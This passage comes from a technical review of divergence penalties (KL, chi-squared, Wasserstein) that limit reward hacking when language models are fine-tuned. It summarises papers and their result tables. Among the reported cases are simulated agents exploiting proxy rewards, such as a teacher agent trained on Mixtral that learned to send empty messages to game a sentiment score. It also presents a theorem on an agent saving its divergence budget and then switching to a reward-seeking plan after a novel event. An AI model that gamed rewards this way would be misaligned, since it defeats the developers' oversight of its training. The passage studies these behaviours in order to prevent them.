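This inequality turns a chi-squared penalty into a form of caution. Write C for 1 + chi-squared. For any β, the possible error ε√C is at most βC + ε²/(4β). Subtracting βC from the proxy reward therefore gives a lower bound on true reward, apart from a constant. A model that maximises this penalised proxy falls short of any other model's true reward by at most

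ε√C + βC + ε²/(4β)

where C now belongs to the other model. With the best β, this is 2ε√C.

Suppose ε is 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-4 sampling with the true reward has a C of 2.3, so the trained model would be at most 0.30 worse than best-of-4. But a model that always gives an answer the base gives once in 10,000 tries has a C of 10,000, and the bound is 20, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Chi-squared protects against rare responses that the proxy overrates, but it does so by holding back all rare responses, including the good ones. That is a serious drawback when the aim is to make a rare correct proof common. If a program can check the proof, ε is close to zero and there is little reason to accept that drawback.

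The guarantee also depends on the developer knowing ε. If the proxy is wrong by 1,000 on a one-in-a-million response, as in the earlier example, a test on 10,000 responses from the base model would miss the error 99 times out of 100. The developer would then set β far too low.

### χPO, a small change to DPO

The practical method in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* is χPO, which is f-DPO with the mixed penalty and the chi-squared part halved. It changes one line of DPO, replacing ln t with t + ln t:

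loss = −ln σ(β(t_w + ln t_w) − β(t_l + ln t_l))

The algorithm also clips the difference inside σ to twice the reward's range. The loss needs the density ratio only for texts in the dataset, so χPO never has to estimate chi-squared over long responses, which is practically impossible to do from samples.

The main theorem compares the trained model with any other model of known C. With high probability, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

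V × exp(2R) × √(C × ln(N/δ)/n)

where R is the range of the true reward, V a limit on the differences in reward that the candidate models imply, N the number of candidate models, δ the permitted chance of failure and n the number of preference pairs. DPO's guarantees depend on the largest C of any candidate model, so one poorly covered candidate can spoil them. For χPO, only the model used for comparison matters.

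The theorem assumes that the base model generated the response pairs, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the candidates include the ideal model for the true reward under the mixed penalty. The factor exp(2R) grows from about 7 for rewards between 0 and 1 to about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5. The best β depends on C, which the developer does not know in advance, and a β chosen without knowing C gives a bound proportional to C instead of √C. The paper also proves that no algorithm can offer this kind of guarantee if preferences do not come from any underlying reward, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

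An example from the paper shows what the method does when the data misses some answers. The base model gives a decent answer half the time, each of two rare answers 0.5 percent of the time, and bad answers otherwise. The decent answer is worth 0.5, one rare answer is worth 1, and the other rare answer and the bad answers are worth 0. A dataset of 100 preference pairs has a 13 percent chance of containing neither rare answer. The reward model may then assign a reward of 1 to the wrong one. The figures below are for the best model under that mistaken reward.

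| Model | β | Decent answer | Overrated answer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| χPO | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| DPO, best β | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| χPO, best β | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

At β = 0.1, DPO ends up worse than the base model. A better β removes much of its disadvantage, but the best DPO model still loses about 0.08 relative to always giving the decent answer, while the best χPO model loses about 0.02. The paper also gives a more complicated case in which DPO fails at every β.

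The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarises Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged each summary against a baseline, and the table gives win rates with standard errors over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
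| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

DPO and χPO perform about equally with the standard settings in the first row. χPO's lead grows as training runs longer or β falls, and at β = 0.005 DPO's summaries almost never win. Repeating the earlier calculation for a 90 percent preference suggests why. At this β, DPO has to make the two log ratios differ by about 440 nats, while χPO can reach the same preference by making the preferred summary about 430 times more likely, a change of about 6 nats.

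As before, the same β does not constrain both methods equally. χPO stayed much closer to the base model in KL, and the table has no DPO runs with a β above 0.05. So the experiment supports χPO as the safer choice when a developer cannot tune β carefully or stop training at the right moment, but it does not show that χPO's best model is better than DPO's.

### Comparing the situations a model reaches

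*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives chi-squared from a definition of reward hacking. The paper calls a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is more lenient than the usual idea of overoptimisation, because a model whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still above the base policy's does not count as hacking.

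Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared))

Each gain is in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy. The proof again uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. We can split the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has variance 1 − r², so its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) × chi-squared), and any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. The theorem assumes that the tuned policy never reaches anything that has zero probability under the base policy.

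This condition is demanding for best-of-n sampling. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the bound guarantees an improvement only when the correlation r is above 0.42 for n = 4, 0.75 for n = 16, and 0.97 for n = 256. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that any policy can improve on the base. A developer can use it to avoid harm by staying close to the base when the bound is negative.

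The chi-squared here compares occupancy measures, which give the fraction of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The usual KL penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in a given situation. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy gives a diabetic patient insulin, and the proxy rewards it for saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step has almost the same action probabilities as the base, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost none of the penalties that compare only action probabilities can guarantee a true improvement.

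The penalty they criticise averages the KL per step, so it does not grow with episode length. A limit on the total KL over all steps would also limit the KL between occupancy measures, by the data processing inequality, though it might be too strict for long tasks. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response to a prompt, but they differ for agents that act over many steps, because each action changes what the agent sees next.

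Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so the method, called ORPO, trains a second neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. That network's output estimates the log density ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in five environments:

- In a traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true aim is short commutes. Unpenalised cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps.
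- In a pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- In the insulin simulation, the proxy emphasises cost and the true reward measures health.
- For a language model, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one supplies the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

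The table shows median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better throughout.

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy, untuned | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
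| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | | 9.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its base. In most environments, whether the penalty compares actions, states or both matters more than which divergence it uses. For insulin, comparing both states and actions instead of actions alone improved the KL result by 24.5, and then changing KL to chi-squared added only 1.3. In the pandemic simulation, KL on states gave the best median. The exception is the tomato world, where chi-squared did clearly better than KL once the penalty covered states.

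For the language model, chi-squared led by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Chi-squared was more consistent between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07. It also generally worked over a wider range of penalty strengths than the action penalties, which agrees with the χPO results. The researchers chose each penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer could not do in practice.

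### Later tests and competing remedies

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) reused the same five environments and found that ORPO's second network received too few updates to estimate the density ratio well. As a result, the policies still visited some situations that the base policy never reached. Training that network for longer greatly reduced those visits and improved the worst-case results. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, the network detected no such situations for any policy, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare events. They prove that the estimate's error shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error could take 16 times as many samples.

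Their own method trains a policy against the worst reward that is still consistent with a correlation of r. This leads to a tighter bound than Theorem 5.1:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − (proxy gain)²)

For best-of-4 sampling at r = 0.9, the new bound raises the guaranteed gain from 0.59 to 0.72 standard deviations. But both bounds become positive under the same condition, so the new one certifies no additional policies as safe. The method achieved better worst-case rewards than ORPO, as expected since it optimises for them, and was competitive on true reward.

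Both methods require someone to supply r. Liu and colleagues searched over several values and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, with 0.4 for the language model. At a correlation of 0.4, Theorem 5.1 could not certify even best-of-4 sampling. A developer might estimate r from a sample of human ratings, but a correlation measured on typical responses is weak evidence about the rare ones that training may lead the model to produce.

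Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Zhao and colleagues that training on a fixed dataset with a reverse KL penalty can also succeed when the data covers only one good policy. This doesn't conflict with χPO's guarantee, because the proof is about reward minus the KL penalty, while χPO's guarantee is about true reward alone. Together, the results show that the claim that KL is provably too weak holds only for particular algorithms and goals.

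Other researchers change something other than the divergence. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises drift in the reward model's internal representation of responses, and reports better results than with a token-level KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) drops the KL penalty and instead discourages large gradients during training. This consistently beat the KL penalty when the strength of each method was tuned separately. A KL penalty with a periodically reset reference model did slightly better, but only with the most accurate reward model, where there was less hacking to prevent. The comparison did not include chi-squared, so it is unclear whether a stricter divergence would have done as well.

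## Should the measure know which answers mean the same thing?

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "This dose is ..." and only three next tokens are possible. Tuning might produce either of two models:

| | "safe" | "harmless" | "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tuned model D | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Tuned model E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

D has switched to a synonym and E to the opposite. Both have a total variation of 0.7, a KL of 1.46 in either direction and a chi-squared of 5.5. Every other f-divergence is also the same for both, because in each model one token's probability has fallen from 0.80 to 0.10 and another's has risen from 0.10 to 0.80.

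### Moving probability at a cost

Optimal transport can tell D from E, but someone first has to supply a table of costs for moving probability between tokens:

| | "safe" | "harmless" | "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "safe" | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| "harmless" | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| "dangerous" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Turning the base into D means moving 0.7 of probability from "safe" to "harmless", which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.07. For E, the distance is 0.7. A third model, F, has probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. We can reach it by moving 0.2 from "safe" to each of the other tokens, for a total of 0.22. Moving 0.4 from "safe" to "harmless" and then 0.2 from "harmless" to "dangerous" also produces F, but the total is 0.24. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total, which for F is 0.22.

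The same measure has a second, "dual" description. Each token gets a score, and two tokens' scores can't differ by more than the distance between the tokens. Moving probability from one token to another then changes the average score by at most the amount moved times that distance, so the average can't change by more than the smallest total over all plans. By the duality theorem, the best choice of scores reaches this limit. For F, scores of 0, 0.1 and 1 raise the average by 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.22.

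The Wasserstein distance is therefore the largest change in the average of any score that differs between two tokens by no more than their cost in the table. The cost table determines which scores must keep nearly the same average when the distance is small. A danger rating of 0 for "safe" and 1 for "dangerous" meets the condition here only because the table puts those two tokens 1 apart.

### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

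Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, used this distance as a penalty in training from human feedback. Their method, WPR, works on one token at a time. At each position of a response from the tuned model, it does the following:

1. Take both models' probabilities for the next token.
2. Set the cost C between two tokens to the distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the reference model. These costs stay fixed during training.
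3. Find the transport plan P that minimises its total cost minus 1/λ times its entropy. The entropy term favours plans that spread probability over many routes, and it makes the problem much faster to solve.
4. The solution has the form P_ij = u_i × exp(−λC_ij) × v_j. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds u and v by alternately rescaling the rows of the plan to match the tuned model and its columns to match the base.
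5. If the model sampled token i, subtract βφ_i from the reward, where φ_i = (1/λ) ln u_i.

The numbers φ are the dual scores, which tend to be high for tokens in a region of meaning where the tuned model puts more probability than the base does. Step 5 in the paper has a minus sign in front of the logarithm, which contradicts the paper's derivation.

*WASD* (Na, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, proves that a small change in the tuned model's probabilities changes the smoothed distance by the sum of each change times its φ_i. Training can therefore treat φ as a constant. But the proof keeps the preceding text fixed, and the average φ in later contexts isn't the distance itself, so WPR's gradient for a whole response is only approximate.

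The smoothing also introduces a bias, because the smoothed distance is smallest when the tuned model is a blurred copy of the base. In the three-token example with λ = 10, the minimum is at probabilities of 0.61, 0.29 and 0.10, so the penalty would push an unchanged model towards "harmless". At WPR's setting of λ = 100, the blur would be negligible in this example. *WASD* removes the bias by subtracting half the smoothed distance between each model and itself. Under suitable conditions on the cost, the result, called the Sinkhorn divergence, is zero only when the models match. Anyone who reports a smoothed distance as a drift figure needs this correction.

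A full table of distances between 200,000 tokens would have 40 billion entries. WPR keeps only the distances from each token to its 512 nearest neighbours and treats the rest as infinite. It also keeps only the 128 most likely tokens under each model, plus the sampled one, and merges all other tokens into a dummy token. With these shortcuts, training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B took 2.5 percent longer than with a KL penalty, and peak memory rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

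### Results against KL and other divergences

Na and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations, using PPO with seven different penalties. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β and reported the best model. GPT-4o then compared responses to 50 prompts, five times. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Penalty | Summaries, against base | Summaries, against reverse KL | Dialogue, against base | Dialogue, against reverse KL |
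|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 85 | | 83 | |
| Forward KL | 32 | 4 | 81 | 56 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 54 | 20 | 74 | 42 |
| α = 0.5 | 72 | 30 | 79 | 52 |
| Total variation | 36 | 5 | 75 | 38 |
| Chi-squared | 90 | 54 | 80 | 34 |
| Wasserstein | 92 | 61 | 85 | 62 |

The Wasserstein penalty has the highest win rate in every column. With 250 judgements per figure, the standard error is about 3 points, so its lead over reverse KL is probably real for these models. The lead was smaller on other models, with the Wasserstein penalty winning 53 percent of comparisons with reverse KL on Gemma-7B and 56 percent on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. CodeGemma-7B solved 8.8 percent of programming problems at the first attempt with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.3 percent with reverse KL.

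The comparison with the other f-divergences is much less informative, because their penalties appear to have the wrong gradient. The paper subtracts βf(t)/t from the reward. Like the k3 estimator in the reward, this penalty has the correct average value but the wrong gradient, except for reverse KL. If tuning has made a token ten times rarer, a forward KL penalty should raise its probability. Subtracting βf(t)/t instead lowers the token's reward by 23β, so training makes it even rarer. The same error affects the other four baselines and could explain why forward KL and total variation did so badly on summaries.

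It is also unclear how much of WPR's advantage comes from meaning. The Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.92 on the summarisation task. Na and colleagues also tested whether each penalty was smaller when the two models' responses were more similar in meaning, as scored automatically by BERTScore. The correlations were weak for both penalties, at 0.22 for Wasserstein and 0.17 for KL on summaries, and 0.17 and 0.02 on dialogue.

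There may also be a numerical problem. On summaries, the ten most likely next tokens were on average about 3.6 apart in embedding space. At λ = 100, step 4 would use exp(−360), which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Unless the software rescales distances or works with logarithms, most tokens would have no usable neighbours and the penalty would behave much like a log ratio. But in an example in the paper, the penalty was small where the model had switched to a similar token and large where it had moved to unrelated ones, which suggests that neighbours did affect the penalty.

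A direct test would scramble the costs so that each token has random neighbours. *WASD* includes this test, but for distillation rather than reward training. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters to imitate one with 1.5 billion, and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method (AMiD) | 23.4 |
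| Same cost for every pair of tokens | 22.1 |
| Scrambled costs | 23.5 |
| Costs from embeddings | 23.9 |

Costs based on real meanings beat scrambled costs by about half a point, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.26 over three training runs. But scrambled costs beat uniform ones by 1.4 points, a gain that meaning can't explain. The evidence that semantic costs help is therefore positive but thin, and it concerns answer quality. Neither paper compares how far models drift at equal reward.

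### When opposites are neighbours

Embeddings are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which lead standard embedding models to place "hot" and "cold" close together. If an embedding put "dangerous" 0.1 away from "safe", the Wasserstein distance would be 0.07 for both D and E, so it would not distinguish the reversal of meaning from the synonym. The reversal's KL would still be 1.46. The earlier Wasserstein guarantee about harmful responses fails for the same reason.

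A model's internal representations often contain the information needed to separate opposites, but a plain distance makes poor use of it. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers recognised pairs of opposites with 91 percent accuracy on average across layers, compared with 72 percent for synonyms. A cost function learned from labelled pairs could therefore work better than raw embedding distance, though someone would have to label the pairs.

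Negation causes similar trouble for whole sentences. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gives overlapping embeddings to captions with and without "not". However, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in models of the same kind, adding "not" does shift the text embedding, by 31 percent of its length and in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score does not reflect the shift properly.

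Measuring a Wasserstein distance token by token adds another difficulty. Suppose the base model would write "It is safe" and the tuned model writes "It is not safe". The penalty applies at the third token, where "not" has replaced "safe". Both models then continue from "It is not" and may well agree on the next word, so the reversal counts as one substitution. Rewording the answer as "There is no danger" may also count as one, of "There" for "It". Which change is larger then depends on the distances between those pairs of tokens, which have little to do with what the sentences mean. Token-level KL also ignores meaning, but it follows the chain rule, which Wasserstein distances do not.

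A developer could instead embed whole responses and use the distances between them as costs. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring systems that improve themselves, measures drift from a baseline response this way, using (1 − cosine similarity)/2 for the two embeddings. It tracks changes in vocabulary separately with Jensen-Shannon, so a change that doesn't show up in one measure may still show up in the other.

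### Choosing the cost means choosing what counts

The choice of distance can reverse a conclusion. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how the writing of people and of language models changes over time. The human's writing changed more than the model's in roughly 70 to 80 percent of matched pairs when change was measured with embeddings of meaning or with emotional and cognitive features, but in only about a quarter when it was measured with weighted word counts. Both results are valid because the two kinds of distance measure different kinds of change.

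This matters if the developer who tunes a model also sets the distances between answers. They could choose distances that make the changes they want look small, perhaps without meaning to. A given f-divergence doesn't use these distances, so everyone who computes it from the same probabilities gets the same figure.

But using an f-divergence is also a choice, because it treats all responses as equally different. Total variation, for example, puts a distance of 1 between every pair. Few people believe that a changed comma matters as much as a changed diagnosis, and a measure that treats them alike will raise many false alarms. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), presents the cost function as an advantage because it can encode knowledge of the task. The survey also says that a badly specified cost can make these methods fail.

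The stronger objection is that designing a cost for safety work requires knowing in advance which differences matter. Suppose the cost is 1 between responses that a classifier labels differently and 0 between all others. The Wasserstein distance then equals the total variation distance between the two models' label distributions. If the labels are "harmful" and "harmless", this is the change in how often the model gives harmful responses, which we could measure directly. A graded cost can capture more, but it will still miss any distinction that its designer left out. It therefore makes sense to report a Wasserstein distance alongside KL, and to fix its cost before tuning begins.

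### Image models and robust preference training

Wasserstein penalties are easier to justify for image generators, whose exact probabilities take a lot of computation. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) penalised an upper bound on the Wasserstein-2 distance between the tuned and pretrained models in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*. This distance averages squared distances and then takes the square root. They prove that without the penalty, repeated training on the model's own reward-weighted images would eventually leave only the highest-scoring image. The penalty let them trade reward against variety.

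In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the usual KL-style penalty and added others that compare the generated images more directly. One of these, the Fréchet distance, compares the means and covariances of image features. Another, maximum mean discrepancy, compares average distances within and between two sets of images. At the same reward, models trained with the added penalties were up to 29 percent more varied and drifted up to 12 percent less than models trained with the KL-style penalty alone. These results support comparing outputs by similarity, but image comparisons avoid a problem that arises with text, where one small word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

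"Wasserstein DPO" uses Wasserstein distance to compare preference datasets, not to compare a tuned model with its base. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains the model to do well on the worst dataset within a given Wasserstein distance of the actual preference data. *TPO* (2026) extends the idea to uncertainty about preference labels, prompts and the weights of different groups. Both methods aim to protect against preferences that differ from those in the data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that here too the transport cost may not match human ideas of similarity. The loss inside these methods is still ordinary DPO, with its log density ratios, so the penalty on drift from the base is still reverse KL.

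## Can a divergence budget serve as a safety guarantee?

A divergence budget is an upper limit on how far a tuned model may move from its base. Its guarantee depends heavily on which divergence it limits. A limit on reverse KL that leaves room for useful training is usually too loose to rule out rare, harmful behaviour. A limit on the maximum density ratio does rule out large increases in such behaviour, but it restricts increases in rare good responses just as much. Neither limit removes harmful behaviour already present in the base model.

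### A limit instead of a price

A penalty lets a model drift as long as the added reward makes up for it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a model can reach a KL of up to 1/β and still match its base on reward minus β times KL. That is 20 nats at β = 0.05 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. A budget sets the maximum drift in advance. For any one reward and budget, some β usually produces the same model, but a developer who picks β learns the drift only after training.

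Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with a constant penalty per token in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Once their agent found a high-scoring strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, but a penalty large enough to stop the strategy kept the agent from learning at all. They switched to a network that takes the remaining KL budget as an input and has an extra output that sets the fraction of that budget to use on the next token. The software then mixes the network's proposed distribution with the base model's until the KL matches the chosen amount.

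### When the evaluator's error is bounded

The simplest guarantee concerns the evaluator, the program or model that supplies the proxy reward. Suppose its error, meaning its score minus the true quality, always lies within an interval of width M. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that if the reverse KL from the base is d, then

change in average error ≤ M√(d/2)

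This bound combines Pinsker's inequality with the earlier limit on how far the average of a bounded score can move. The table gives the bound for an evaluator that is never far wrong (M = 0.2) and for one where we know only that scores and true quality both lie between 0 and 1 (M = 2).

| Reverse KL from the base | Largest change, M = 0.2 | Largest change, M = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
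| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 4.5 |

At 2 nats or more, the bound gives no information, because an error with range M can't change by more than M anyway. For M = 2, if the evaluator is right on average about the base model's responses, its average error after tuning cannot exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 at half a nat, so it gives no information from there on. Best-of-4 sampling can already produce a divergence of up to 0.64 nats.

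The bound also gives a test for whether a higher score means a better model. If the score rose by more than M√(d/2), true quality must have risen too. But by the same argument, a score between 0 and 1 can rise by at most √(d/2), so no model can pass the test when M is 1 or more, whatever the budget. The test is useful only to someone who already knows that the evaluator's errors span a smaller range than its scores.

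A small budget also leaves the evaluator's worst mistake within reach. In one of Wahi's numerical examples, a worthless answer that the base gives half the time receives a score of 0.9. Shifting probability towards it lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.04 and raises the average score to 0.87, at a KL of only 0.44 nats. The average error grows by 0.39, close to the maximum increase of 0.44 that the bound permits. In another example, a model 0.28 nats from its base has a smaller average error than one 0.013 nats away, because the first moved away from the overrated answer and the second moved towards it.

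### Limits on behaviour and limits on edits

Developers can also change a system's behaviour by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. A natural budget for this is a cap on the number of edits, added examples or tokens. Wahi calls such a cap an artifact constraint and contrasts it with a behavioural constraint, which limits how much the system's outputs change.

The bound above requires a constraint on behaviour rather than on the amount of text changed, because a one-line instruction can change nearly every response, while several added pages may change hardly any. Limits on the number of edits also have loopholes, since one edit can replace a large block of text, and a limit on each round allows any amount of change over many rounds.

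Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of a judge's criteria from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. An edit budget is still useful because a reviewer can read a short edit, but someone has to measure the system's behaviour separately.

### Why Cohen and colleagues prefer KL to total variation

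Cohen and colleagues want a divergence budget to keep an agent from using extreme strategies that score well but that no trusted person would use. They defend reverse KL because, when it is finite, any outcome with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under the tuned model. Chi-squared, Jeffreys and the maximum density ratio share this property, while total variation, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon do not.

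One theorem shows that when a model is tuned to maximise expected reward within a total variation budget, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward. If some other action had gained probability, we could transfer a little of that gain to a reward-maximising one. This would raise expected reward without raising total variation, so the tuned model could not have been the best one within the budget. The theorem holds even if the base is a perfectly trustworthy person. If the highest-scoring strategy is a hack, a budget of 0.01 can be enough for the agent to use it one time in a hundred.

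The defence of KL is weaker for language models, because they give every text some positive probability. How much a budget limits a harmful behaviour therefore depends on how improbable that behaviour is under the base model. With a budget of d nats, tuning can make any outcome certain if its base probability is at least e⁻ᵈ. That threshold is about 1 in 22,000 for 10 nats and 1 in 485 million for 20.

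### Close to the imitator, far from the humans

A base model usually imitates human writing, and we trust the humans rather than the imitation. Keeping a tuned model close to its base in KL divergence does not guarantee that it stays close to the humans, because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Two models can each be close to a third and still be infinitely far apart.

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, trusted people never take some action, but the base model, uncertain about this, takes it 5 percent of the time. The KL divergence with the humans first is 0.05 nats, so the base is a good imitation by the standard used to train it. A tuned model identical to the base has used none of its divergence budget, yet its KL divergence from the humans, with the tuned model first, is infinite.

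Training a model to imitate humans minimises KL(humans ‖ imitator), which hardly penalises the imitator for giving small probabilities to things those humans would never do. Reward training can then increase those probabilities.

### An unprecedented event can make reward-seeking cheap

The main theorem in the paper takes this further. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted humans behave. Shorter programs get more weight, with each extra bit of length halving it. The argument runs as follows:

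1. Take any hypothesis about the humans. Construct a second one that makes identical predictions until some event E first happens, and from then on follows a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
3. If E has never happened, both hypotheses have predicted every past action equally well. No amount of data has changed their relative weight.
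4. Once E happens, the imitator therefore gives at least a share 2^(−Δ) of its predictions to the reward-seeking plan.
5. An agent that switches to that plan has a KL from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues.

Δ includes the lengths of the descriptions of the reward, the event and a number that sets the target value, plus a constant for the planning code. The agent can imitate the base and save its whole budget until a suitable event occurs. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

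The theorem doesn't show that every budget fails. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the plan could require up to 693 nats, and the theorem wouldn't establish whether a lifetime budget of 20 nats is safe. By this argument, 20 nats would be enough for the plan only if the whole description fit into 28 bits. But budgets set per token soon become large. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token has a total budget of 693 nats after 69,300 tokens, which a long-running agent can easily produce.

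The ideal imitator is also uncomputable, and a trained network only loosely resembles it. Cohen and colleagues argue that more careful and open-minded prediction should bring real systems closer to it. That is plausible, but the theorem gives no rate at which the problem would appear in practice.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in a real model by tuning an agent based on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the untuned Mixtral played the student. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

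The KL budget for the whole conversation was 10 or 20 nats, reached gradually during the first half of training. The researchers trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents learned to send empty messages. When the teacher sent one, the student tended to send an empty reply, which the classifier treated as neutral and scored 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, the base model also continued the pattern of silence, so staying silent added very little. The 20-nat agents also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more reward, into the conversation. The 10-nat agents could not establish complete silence within their budget, but they used almost all of it moving towards silence.

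GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent named first, with 95 percent margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Even the smaller budget allowed a clearly worse teacher. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They infer that their agents, even when within 10 nats of the base model, are probably more than 10 nats from the human writers. This inference rests on a guess about the training data, which they did not measure.

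Cohen and colleagues also trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budget, which halved the average KL per token. Empty messages stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and became more frequent for the 20-nat agents, since more of the conversation came after the switch. KL per token can therefore fall even when a model has changed just as much, and they advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

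The experiment supports the theory's claim that a tuned agent can diverge from its base once to enter a simple pattern that the base will then continue. It doesn't test the role of unprecedented events or show that the best strategies are usually simple. The outcome, a silent teacher, is also far from catastrophic, and the reward was a poor one.

### A base that asks for help

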